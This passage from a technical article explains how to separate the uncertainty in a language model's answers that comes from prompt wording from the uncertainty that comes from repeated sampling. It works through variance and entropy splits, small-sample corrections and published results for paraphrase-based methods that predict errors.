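| D | 0.2 | 0.3025 | 0.16 | 0.666 | 0.500 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.1075 | 0.08 | 0.312 | 0.250 |

The total variance of 0.1875 is therefore 0.1075 between wordings plus 0.08 within them. The total entropy of 0.562 nats is 0.312 between wordings plus 0.250 within them. Wording accounts for 57% of the variance and 56% of the entropy.

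The two shares need not be this close, because variance and entropy weight differences in different ways. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same kind of split holds for any concave measure of uncertainty, meaning one for which pooling several distributions never gives less uncertainty than the average of their separate uncertainties. The choice between measures is mostly practical. Variance suits numbers and yes/no answers. With three or more categories, such as butterfly species, variance would depend on the arbitrary order in which they were numbered, and entropy avoids this.

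Wording D alone contributes 70% of the between-wording variance. Without it, only one of the remaining 15 answers is "no", and the between-wording share drops to 14%. The researcher should therefore check that D asks the same question as the other wordings before reporting that the model is sensitive to wording.

### How small samples exaggerate the effect of wording

Five answers give only a rough idea of a wording's true "yes" rate. If the model answered "yes" with a probability of 75% under every wording, one wording might still produce three "yes" answers and another five. The calculation would put this chance difference into the between-wording part. When wording has no effect, the expected between-wording share of the variance is

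(V − 1) / (Vn − 1)

The formula gives the share expected when all the answers are shuffled and assigned to the wordings at random. With four wordings and five answers per wording, the expected share is 3/19, or about 16%.

| Answers per wording | Share expected by chance, 4 wordings | Share expected by chance, 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 43% | 47% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% |
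| 25 | 3% | 4% |

Collecting more answers per wording reduces this share, but adding wordings does not. The 14% in the three-wording result above is exactly the share expected by chance, 2/14. A single "no" has to fall under one of the wordings, so it isn't evidence that wording matters.

With one answer per wording, the calculation counts all the variation as an effect of wording, even if some of it has another cause. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures robustness to changed prompts, therefore treats its prompt component as an upper bound on the effect of the changes. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated answers from one model accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% in fluency. A study with one answer per model and prompt would have counted this variation as an effect of the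 prompts or of the choice of model.

Shuffling can also test whether chance explains the differences between wordings. In the butterfly example, five "no" answers can be distributed among 20 places in 15,504 ways, and 304 of these (2%) separate the wordings at least as strongly as the observed answers do. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for this one question. In a test of 1,000 questions, though, some should show a separation this strong by chance.

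### Subtracting the noise

Once we know that wording matters, we still need to measure how much. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (Goda, 2016) gives an estimator by Sun and colleagues that is right on average even with few answers. When every wording has the same number of answers, the estimator works as follows.

1. Compute the variance of the "yes" rates, dividing by V − 1 instead of V. Here this is 0.43/3 = 0.143.
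2. Multiply each wording's own variance by n/(n − 1), because a small sample understates it. The results are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.1.
3. Divide this mean by n. The result, 0.02, is the variance that sampling noise adds to the rates.
4. Subtract it from the result of step 1, which leaves 0.123.

The corrected figure is higher than the original 0.1075, even though the correction removes noise. Step 1 treats the four wordings as a sample of all those the paraphraser could have written, and it raises the estimate because a small sample tends to understate the spread. If only these four wordings matter, for example because a company uses exactly these four prompts, the corrected variance is 0.1075 − 0.015 = 0.0925. Both figures are valid, but they describe the spread across different sets of wordings, so a report should state which one it gives.

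The estimate can also be negative. If four wordings each produce four "yes" answers out of five, their rates are identical and the formula gives 0 − 0.04 = −0.04. A true variance cannot be negative, but researchers should keep such values when they average over many questions. Replacing them with zero would raise the low estimates without lowering the high ones that offset them, so the average would be too high.

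The number of model calls usually limits the design. Goda notes that with this estimator, the best number of answers per wording stays bounded as the budget of calls grows, so a larger budget should mostly be used for more wordings. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), which analyses the uncorrected variance of the averages, also supports using more groups when differences between groups cause most of the variation.

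Two answers per wording are enough for an unbiased estimate. Goda describes a version in which x_v is the first answer to wording v, x′_v is the second, and the between-wording variance is their covariance:

(1/(V − 1)) Σ (x_v − x̄)(x′_v − x̄′)

The two draws are made independently, so any correlation between them must come from the wording. The estimate for a single question is very noisy, but the noise averages out over a large test set.

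Entropy has the same problem but no equally simple correction. Entropy computed from a small sample tends to be too low, and the error is larger for five answers than for 20. The within-wording entropy is therefore too low by more than the total entropy is, which makes the difference between them too high. Shuffling the 20 butterfly answers among the wordings gives an average between-wording entropy of 0.097 nats, or 17% of the total. This is the average we would expect if wording had no effect, but subtracting it from the measured 0.312 would usually remove too much. Wordings A and B never produced "no", so they probably contribute less noise than the shuffled answers do.

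If the model's token probabilities are available, researchers can avoid the problem for one-word answers by using the probability of "yes" under each wording in place of p_v. At temperature zero, almost all the variation lies between wordings because the setting removes the variation from sampling, not because the model has become more sensitive to wording.

### Extending the split to many questions

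A test set adds another source of variation, because different questions should have different answers. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide the variance of a model's numerical answers into three shares that add up to one:

- differences between intents, meaning what the user wants to know
- differences between wordings of the same intent
- differences between repeated answers to the same wording

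Researchers asked five open models for estimates in areas such as transport, health and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents, which differed in one detail, such as a person's income. They made ten paraphrases by translating the question through a chain of languages and back into English, then collected 25 answers to each prompt. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variance in the answers from the two smallest models and about 50% for the larger ones.

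The larger models also had a higher share of variance from wording, which Kunievsky and Evans interpret as greater sensitivity to phrasing. Part of the difference may arise because the shares must add up to 100%. The small models' repeated answers varied a great deal, so the other two shares were small. When repeated answers become more consistent, those two shares grow even if the model reacts to wording exactly as before. Comparing models therefore requires the variances themselves as well as the shares.

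Wording's share of the variation also depends on which total is used. On a question about waiting times, Llama 3.3 70B had shares of 0.76 for intent, 0.14 for wording and 0.09 for repeated answers. For someone who asks one fixed question, differences between intents are irrelevant, so wording accounts for 0.14/(0.14 + 0.09), or 61%, of the variation that remains.

Kunievsky and Evans use the entropy version of the split for decisions without a natural numerical scale. They asked the models to approve or reject loans for 12 invented applicants, again with ten wordings and 25 answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B's decisions depended strongly on the applicant's profile, but they also varied noticeably with the wording for the same applicant. Kunievsky and Evans did not correct the entropies for sample size. With 250 answers per applicant, the expected inflation of the wording effect is only about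 0.02 nats for a yes/no decision, which should matter little unless the effect is very small.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Free-text answers must be grouped by meaning before their shares can be calculated, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups them using a small model that tests whether two answers entail each other. The entropy formula then uses the share of answers in each group.

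*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that a large language model did this grouping better than the entailment model. Whichever model does the grouping, the researcher should group the answers to all the wordings together, because grouping them separately for each wording would leave no way to tell which groups correspond. Grouping errors can also look like paraphrase uncertainty. If one wording tends to produce full sentences and another single words, a model that fails to match equivalent answers will count a difference in format as a difference in meaning.

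Free text makes the small-sample problem worse because the answers can fall into many meaning groups. Suppose each of four wordings gets five answers, and all 20 answers have different meanings. The total entropy is ln 20, or 3.00 nats. The entropy within each wording is ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so the between-wording part is 1.39 nats, or 46% of the total. Shuffling the answers among the wordings would give the same result, so it is not evidence that wording matters.

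*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) corrects the entropy with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If f₁ is the number of meanings that appear only once among n answers, the estimated coverage is 1 − f₁/n. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two meanings appear once, so the coverage is 0.8, which suggests about five meanings in all (4/0.8), one of them unseen. The correction reduces each group's share to allow for the missing meaning and gives rare groups more weight, which raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42 nats.

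Their full method also uses graded similarity between answers to estimate the number of meanings. They tested it on five open models, using the entropy from 100 answers as the reference. On a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error of estimates from ten answers from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. This is a clear improvement for a pooled set of answers, but the correction may help less with the split, because five answers to one wording give little information about the missing meanings, and the coverage formula gives zero if all five differ.

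### Measuring distances instead of groups

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different. Walha and colleagues give the example of "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures, which differ by degrees. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox and colleagues avoid groups by representing each answer as an embedding. They compute the variance in every dimension of these vectors and add up the results. The sum is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and it splits like ordinary variance:

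U_total = U_between + U_within

If every "yes" in the butterfly example has the vector (1, 0) and every "no" has (0, 1), the method gives a total variance of 0.375, with 0.215 between wordings and 0.16 within them. Each figure is double the earlier one, so the between-wording share is still 57%. With real embeddings, answers with similar meanings add less variation than unrelated ones. The result then depends on which answers have similar vectors, and two incompatible dates may have similar vectors.

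Walha and colleagues also use similarities, but still compute a form of entropy. They build a table of the similarity between every pair of answers, divide each entry by the number of answers, and compute the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarize it. If "yes" and "no" have a similarity of zero, this gives the usual 0.562 nats for the butterfly answers. If their similarity were 0.9, as it might be for near-synonyms, the same counts would give 0.158 nats.

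Cox and colleagues summarize the split in a prompt sensitivity ratio:

ρ = (U_between + ε) / (U_total + 2ε)

The constant ε is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero when all the answers agree. They used the ratio to compare two versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion weights. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the chat version was trained further, partly on human ratings of its replies. Each model gave 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. The table gives the average ratios as percentages, with two baselines for a model whose answers do not depend on wording.

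| Wordings × answers | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat | Baseline 1/n | Baseline (V − 1)/(Vn − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 6 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 25.5 | 32.1 | 16.7 | 9.1 |
| 3 × 4 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 |
| 4 × 3 | 44.2 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| 6 × 2 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 50.0 | 45.5 |

With two answers per wording, Cox and colleagues' baseline is 50%, so a ratio of 53% does not show that wording causes more than half of the uncertainty. A model insensitive to wording would produce most of that figure. The baseline is 1/n for n answers per wording, because the average of n independent answers has 1/n the variance of a single answer. This is exact if the variance between the wordings' averages is calculated with V − 1 in the denominator, where V is the number of wordings. However, the two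 parts add up to the variance of the pooled answers only if the denominator is V. The baseline is then (V − 1)/(Vn − 1), which is always lower than 1/n but approaches it as the number of wordings grows.

The chat model's ratio is higher than the base model's in every row, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. The constant ε could also explain the difference. When all 12 answers to a question agree, both variances are zero and the ratio is ε/2ε, or 50%. A model that gives unanimous answers more often therefore gets an average closer to 50%, whether or not it is sensitive to wording. Chat training may well make unanimous answers more common, since Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback narrowed the range of a model's answers.

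The sizes of the gaps fit this explanation. Suppose neither model reacted to wording, but the share of TriviaQA questions with unanimous answers was 12 percentage points higher for the chat model. With the 1/n baseline, the gaps between the models would be 4.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 0 points from the top row to the bottom. The actual gaps are 4.0, 2.7, 2.1 and 0.7. A gap caused by a real difference in sensitivity should also shrink from top to bottom, because noise dilutes it more when each wording has fewer answers, but only by about 40%. The actual gap shrinks by 82% on both test sets.

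Unanimous answers therefore probably explain much of the difference in the ratio, but confirming this would require counting the questions that have them. The chat model may still be more sensitive to wording, since paraphrasing improved error prediction much more for it than for the base model. Ratios above 50% in the bottom row also suggest that wording had some effect on both models, because neither noise nor unanimous answers would push the average above 50%. A safer summary is the sum of U_between over all questions divided by the sum of U_total, because questions with unanimous answers add nothing to either sum.

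### Epistemic or aleatoric?

Cox and colleagues call the uncertainty between wordings epistemic and the uncertainty within each wording aleatoric. Hou and colleagues reverse these labels in an almost identical calculation, but they vary something different.

Hou and colleagues call their method input clarification ensembling. A language model writes several clarifications of an ambiguous question, each settling on one meaning. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might state that the country is the United States and another that it is France. A model then answers each clarified question several times. The entropy of the answers splits into a part within clarifications and a part between them, which Hou and colleagues call aleatoric.

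Both choices of label depend on what a perfect model would do. It would still give different answers about the United States and France, so disagreement between clarifications remains however good the model is. But it would give the same answers to two paraphrases with the same meaning, so a better model would remove that disagreement. The entropy identity can't be used to choose between the labels, because it holds no matter which part of the prompt is varied.

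Hou and colleagues' results partly support their interpretation. They tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset where people had marked the ambiguous questions. With clarifications written by GPT-4, the between-clarification entropy averaged 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for unambiguous ones. The AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy without a split. It rose to 0.898 with the clarifications supplied in the test set, so the quality of GPT-4's clarifications had greatly limited detection. When the researchers clarified the questions a second time, the disagreement was much lower.

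However, 0.28 is well above zero. An unambiguous question should need no clarification, so sampling noise, invented ambiguities or sensitivity to the added words must have caused this part. Hou and colleagues also used paraphrases as clarifications when they tested total uncertainty on factual questions and mathematics problems, by asking the model to rephrase each question. By the reasoning above, disagreement between the answers to faithful rephrasings would be epistemic.

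Both papers' labels are less convincing for the within part. If a model doesn't know whether the photograph shows monarchs or viceroys, it may answer "yes" half of the time under every wording. Cox and colleagues would count this variation as aleatoric because it all occurs within wordings, although a better model could remove it. Hou and colleagues would count variation that remains after clarification as epistemic, but a clarified request can still have several good answers. They acknowledge that their use of "epistemic" differs from the traditional definition.

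Later papers add categories whose names do not always match what the calculations measure. Kunievsky and Evans call the variation among answers to the same wording "model uncertainty" or "residual uncertainty", and note that it mixes random sampling, missing knowledge and openness in the task.

Taparia and colleagues call the entropy across paraphrases "input ambiguity", the entropy across adapters "knowledge gaps" and the entropy across repeated draws "decoding randomness". They suggest asking the user to clarify in the first case, looking up information or adding training data in the second, and changing the sampling method in the third. This is useful only if each entropy comes from the cause it is named after. A model can give different answers to a clear question when someone rewords it, and then asking the user what they meant would not help.

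Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) use four categories of uncertainty in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*. Their model paraphrases a question, clarifies the paraphrase, answers it and checks the answer, and they repeat this chain many times.

| Name | What they calculate |
|---|---|
| Surface-form uncertainty | How far the paraphrases differ in wording from the original |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | How far the clarifications differ in meaning from the paraphrases |
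| Epistemic uncertainty | The entropy of the checked answers |
| Operational uncertainty | How far the checked answers differ from the first answers |

The surface-form score does not use the answers, so it does not measure paraphrase uncertainty. A paraphraser with a large vocabulary would raise it even if the model's answer never changed. The epistemic score includes variation from paraphrases and clarifications as well as from missing knowledge. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may not separate the sources completely.

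Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting the Unknown*, name another four sources: an underspecified prompt, model quality, task variability, and different phrasings of the same answer. They prove, within their theoretical model, that uncertainty falls as the prompt becomes more informative, and compare this with how epistemic uncertainty behaves. The user can reduce ambiguity by adding details, but retraining the model cannot remove it, so whether it counts as reducible depends on who is trying to reduce it and whether they are allowed to change the question.

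*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as H(p*) and epistemic uncertainty as KL(p* ‖ p), where p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's. Neither definition refers to wordings or copies. When a question has one correct answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives that answer. The pooled butterfly answers are 75% "yes" and 25% "no", so if the photograph determines the answer, the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.75, or 0.288 nats, whichever answer is right. Large disagreement between faithful paraphrases of such a question is therefore a sign of epistemic uncertainty under this definition too.

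This reasoning fails when several answers are correct. Tomov and colleagues estimated p* from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer, which is a debatable standard but gives a fixed reference. When a model is asked to name one princess in *Frozen*, the estimated p* is 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model with these probabilities has an entropy of 0.63 nats and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06 nats, but its epistemic uncertainty is 0.89 nats. If both models give the same probabilities under every paraphrase, the between-wording part is zero for both.

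## Testing whether paraphrase disagreement predicts errors

Disagreement between a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question can serve as a warning if it tends to be higher on the questions the model gets wrong. Testing this requires questions with known answers.

1. Choose the answer to judge, such as the model's answer to the original wording, and mark it right or wrong.
2. Ask the question in several wordings and compute a disagreement score without using the correct answer.
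3. Do this for every question and check whether the wrong answers have higher scores.

AUROC measures how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. If the score is a confidence between 0 and 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far it is from the actual accuracy. The researcher groups answers into bands of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, usually giving more weight to bands with more answers. For example, if 60 answers have an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75%, and another 40 have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 55%, the gaps are 15 and 5 points and the ECE is 11 points. Lowering every confidence by the same amount can reduce the ECE without changing the AUROC, so a lower ECE does not always mean that a score is better at finding errors. The researcher can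 also test the score in use through selective answering, which means withholding the answers with high uncertainty and reporting the accuracy of the rest along with the coverage, the share of questions still answered.

### Equal budgets

A fair test compares V wordings asked n times each with one wording asked Vn times, because extra answers improve an uncertainty estimate even if the wording never changes. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox and colleagues found that increasing the number of answers to a single wording from six to twelve raised GPT-3.5's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.790 to 0.835. If a study compared twelve answers to paraphrased questions with six answers to a single wording, readers could mistake this gain for an effect of paraphrasing.

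Cox and colleagues used twelve answers per question and varied only how they divided those answers among wordings. They used 1,000 questions from each dataset, repeated each experiment five times, and had GPT-3.5 grade the answers. The table gives the AUROC of the total embedding variance, which is the sum of the between-wording and within-wording parts.

| Wordings × answers | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | Llama 2 base, TriviaQA | Llama 2 chat, TriviaQA | Llama 2 base, Natural Questions | Llama 2 chat, Natural Questions |
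|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 | 0.881 | 0.828 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.779 | 0.729 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

For GPT-3.5, the best division raised the AUROC by 0.039 on TriviaQA and 0.028 on Natural Questions. Results for the same division typically varied by about 0.01 between runs, so these gains are unlikely to be due to sampling chance, though chance could explain why four wordings did better than six on TriviaQA. The Llama 2 chat model gained 0.044 and 0.050, while the base model gained almost nothing. On TriviaQA, six answers to six different wordings (AUROC 0.849) also predicted GPT-3.5's errors slightly better than twelve answers to one wording.

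The gain does not depend on measuring disagreement between wordings. With four wordings on TriviaQA, the within-wording variance alone had an AUROC of 0.869, nearly as high as the between-wording variance (0.870) or the total (0.874). A single wording may happen to make the model unusually confident, and using several wordings averages this out.

On Natural Questions, the choice of score mattered more than paraphrasing. The AUROC of ordinary entropy barely changed, from 0.544 with one wording to 0.545 with six. Switching from entropy to embedding variance raised the AUROC by 0.148 with a single wording, about five times the gain from paraphrasing with embedding variance.

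These results are strong for the models of that time, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are now several generations old. The budget also doesn't count writing the paraphrases, which adds little if one request produces all of them.

### Errors that the paraphrases introduce

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, use paraphrases to choose the answer as well as to estimate confidence in it. The model under test rewrites a multiple-choice question ten times, leaving the answer options unchanged, and answers each version greedily. The most common answer becomes the prediction, and its share of the ten answers becomes the confidence. They compare four rewriting instructions: replace words with synonyms, change the sentence structure, reconstruct the question more freely, or expand it with more detail.

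The paper reports AUROC gains of 10 to 40 points, but these are over a baseline that gives every answer 100% confidence and so has an AUROC of 0.5 by definition. Comparisons with token probabilities and repeated sampling are more informative. The table shows results for two of the three models on ARC-Challenge. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. It penalizes both inaccurate answers and misplaced confidence, so lower is better.

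| Model and method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, token probabilities | 74.2% | 0.741 | 0.503 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated sampling | 74.6% | 0.600 | 0.511 |
| Mistral-7B, expanded questions | 60.2% | 0.847 | 0.509 |
| Llama-2-13B, token probabilities | 50.8% | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Llama-2-13B, repeated sampling | 46.2% | 0.753 | 0.679 |
| Llama-2-13B, expanded questions | 44.1% | 0.784 | 0.715 |

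Expanding the questions gave the highest AUROC for both models, but Mistral's accuracy dropped by 14 points. This makes the AUROCs harder to compare, because the methods are no longer scored on the same errors. A bad rewrite can cause both disagreement and a wrong answer that the model would not otherwise have given. These added errors are easy to detect, so they raise the AUROC.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The original question asks what part of the digestive system "first causes chemical changes to food", and the options include saliva in the mouth and enzymes in the stomach. The expanded version asks which organ or region starts the process "through enzyme secretion". That phrase could steer a model towards the options that mention enzymes and away from saliva, the correct answer.

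Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works. Suppose answer A leads answer B by a logit margin m, and each rewording adds a random shift from a logistic distribution with scale s. The share of rewordings that produce A is then

1 / (1 + exp(−m / s))

With s = 1, this is exactly the softmax probability of A. Paraphrasing would therefore recover a probability that many commercial providers do not reveal. A larger s has the same effect as a higher temperature. But if s were the same for every question, questions with larger margins would still have higher confidence, so the AUROC would be the same as for token probabilities. The higher AUROC in the experiment must have another cause, such as the changed set of errors, or rewording affecting some questions more than others.

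Judging the model's answer to the original question, and using the paraphrases only for the score, avoids most of these problems. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, do this. They send the model the original prompt and k altered versions, then compute

c = Σ w_i s(y₀, y_i) / Σ w_i

where y₀ is the answer to the original prompt, y_i is the answer to altered version i, s measures how similar two answers are, and w_i measures how similar the altered prompt is to the original. A poor paraphrase therefore counts for less. Their example is the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 wrongly answered no, with a likelihood of 92%, so repeated sampling would nearly always have produced the same error. Of four paraphrases, two produced yes and two produced no, which lowered the confidence to 0.50.

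Across five models and four question sets, Gao and colleagues report that SPUQ halved the ECE on average, with most of the improvement coming from the first five altered prompts. Besides rewording prompts, they also raised the temperature, which makes answers more varied and reduces overconfidence even when the prompt stays the same. They chose the combination of changes using 30 sample questions. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, four of the five tuning runs selected paraphrases and one selected meaningless extra characters, and all five selected a higher temperature. The halved ECE is good evidence for the combined changes, but it does not show how much paraphrasing contributed.

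### Comparing the questions as well as the answers

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures the diversity of the questions that could have led to a given answer.

1. ChatGPT writes nine paraphrases, which makes ten wordings with the original.
2. The model answers each wording several times, and the program picks one answer per wording at random.
3. The program measures the similarity of every pair of wordings and every pair of answers, which gives two tables. It divides each row by its total, so that the rows add up to one. Call the results P_x for the wordings and P_y for the answers.
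4. It multiplies the tables to get P = P_y P_x and computes −Σ P_ii ln P_ii over the ten diagonal entries.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new picks from the same answers and averages the results.

If different wordings have a similarity of 0.8, the score rises from 2.30 when all ten answers are identical to 2.57 when they are completely unrelated. But if the similarity measure rates all ten wordings as identical in meaning, every entry of P_x is 0.1 and the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. The method can therefore detect disagreement only when the paraphrases are rated as somewhat different in meaning, which is an odd requirement for a measure of inconsistency between equivalent questions.

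On all five datasets with GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had a higher AUROC than the existing methods tested. Its AUROC ranged from 0.695 on GSM8K to 0.788 on TriviaQA, but the margins of error were about 0.05, larger than its lead on several datasets. With only one answer per wording, instead of several, its AUROC on the multiple-choice set MMLU fell from 0.780 to 0.604, and it beat its best competitor only on TriviaQA. One competitor, kernel language entropy, scored between 0.33 and 0.36 on every dataset. Because these scores are consistently worse than guessing, the sign of the measure is probably reversed, and correcting it would give 0.64 to 0.67.

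### Results on newer models

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared SPUQ and Inv-Entropy with nine methods that repeat the original prompt, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They judged all eleven methods on the same low-temperature answers, so differences in AUROC come from the uncertainty scores and not from the answers.

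The table shows their results averaged over the four models. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT are two of the methods that repeat one prompt. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the repeated answers support the answer being judged. The last two rows come from asking the model to list several candidate answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to one.

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | CoQA |
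|---|---|---|---|
| SPUQ | 0.803 | 0.796 | 0.728 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.799 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.733 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.782 | 0.803 | 0.763 |
| Stated probabilities, one reply | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.754 |
| Stated probabilities, several replies | 0.840 | 0.841 | 0.795 |

SPUQ and Inv-Entropy had the two highest averages of the eleven methods on TriviaQA but the two lowest on CoQA. A plausible explanation is that CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, where questions often depend on earlier ones, so paraphrasing a question like "What did he do next?" may easily change what it refers to. The results do not test this explanation.

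The results for GPT-5-mini follow the same pattern. SPUQ's AUROC was 0.786 on TriviaQA and 0.807 on HotpotQA, higher than any of the nine repeated-prompt methods, but on CoQA it was 0.716, below the best of the nine at 0.763. Changing the prompt can therefore still help predict errors in a reasoning model. Unlike the equal-budget test, however, this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording, because SPUQ also combines the answers differently from the other methods. The advantage that Cox and colleagues measured may be larger or smaller in current models.

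Of the eleven scores, Inv-Entropy had the best average ECE but the worst average AUROC. Wang and Zhang caution that most of these scores are not probabilities and need converting before anyone can compute an ECE, so AUROC is the safer comparison.

### Cheaper signals

The probabilities stated in a single reply had an average AUROC of 0.771 over the three datasets, compared with 0.776 for SPUQ. For someone who pays for each request, that difference would hardly justify the additional answers SPUQ needs. Averaging the stated probabilities over several replies raised the AUROC to 0.825, so even someone with a larger budget might do better with this method than with SPUQ.

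Another simple test is to repeat the same prompt and check whether the answer changes. Arana, Carandang et al. (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, did this with 130 prompts and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). Each model answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.7, and the majority answer counted as its prediction. The entropy of the five answers predicted errors with an AUROC ranging from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Sonnet. When all five answers agreed, 9.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 61.6% when at least one differed. Answering only the unanimous cases, which made up 81% of the total, raised accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%.

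The AUROC by task was 0.680 for school mathematics, 0.656 for multiple-choice questions and 0.963 for instructions such as listing three colours in a specified format. The last figure is misleading because the "answer" for those prompts was whether the reply satisfied the instruction, so the entropy was calculated from the correctness marks. If replies can be checked automatically, an uncertainty score isn't needed to find the bad ones.

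Repeated sampling does worse at predicting errors when the temperature is low. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, asked six open models to choose among seven diagnoses for published case reports, at a temperature of 0.2. At that temperature, resampling seldom changes the answer when the model gives one diagnosis a much higher probability than the others.

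| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Errors at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 46.4% | 0.760 | 47.9% |
| Agreement over eight prompt wordings | 52.0% | 0.694 | 42.5% |
| Repeated sampling of one prompt | 76.7% | 0.584 | 21.1% |

Agreement between wordings distinguished right from wrong answers better than repeated sampling did, and the probability of the chosen option did so better still. The AUROC is not enough to choose a system, as the last column shows. Repeated sampling hardly distinguished right from wrong answers, yet its accepted answers had half as many errors as those from the eight wordings, because its answers were much more accurate overall. The AUROC measures how well each method separates its own right and wrong answers, not how many of each there are.

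### Answer sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and lets the user choose in advance how often the set should contain the correct one. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to multiple-choice questions.

1. A language model writes up to six paraphrases of each question.
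2. Qwen3-8B reads each wording, and the program records the model's last-layer hidden state.
3. A small classifier, trained on questions with known answers, converts the hidden state into a probability for each option.
4. Each option's score is one minus its average probability over the wordings. An unlikely option has a high score.
5. On n separate calibration questions, the program collects the scores of the correct options. The threshold is the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses the user will tolerate.
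6. For a new question, the program returns every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions and the new one would not change their joint probability. The 90% is an average over questions, so the sets could contain the correct answer 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The paper calls this 90% "coverage", which is unrelated to coverage in selective answering.

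The assumption can fail when the calibration questions have their original wording and users phrase theirs differently. Xin and colleagues prove that their method still keeps the guarantee then if the paraphraser is "distributionally closed", meaning that paraphrasing a paraphrase produces each wording with the same probability as paraphrasing the original. A real paraphraser is unlikely to satisfy this exactly. If its rewrites stay close to the sentence it receives, a second rewrite will move further from the original than the first.

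They tested this by rewording only the test questions, with a target of including the correct answer 90% of the time. On five general datasets, the prediction sets included it 92.1% to 95.9% of the time and contained an average of 1.00 to 2.26 of the six options. A simpler version, adapted from SPUQ, averaged the model's option probabilities over the paraphrases. Its sets included the correct answer only 84.8% to 88.2% of the time, so averaging over paraphrases is not enough by itself to meet the target when the wording changes.

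The trained classifier accounted for about 97% of the total reduction in set size. With the model's own probabilities and one wording, the average set had 2.89 options. A classifier trained only on the original questions reduced this to 1.37, adding paraphrases to its training reduced it to 1.36, and averaging over six wordings reduced it to 1.33. A user who has thousands of labelled questions and access to hidden states can therefore get most of this reduction without paraphrasing. Averaging over wordings had a clearer effect on consistency. It reduced by 16% the number of options that entered or left the set when the question was reworded.

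### Errors that stay the same under every wording

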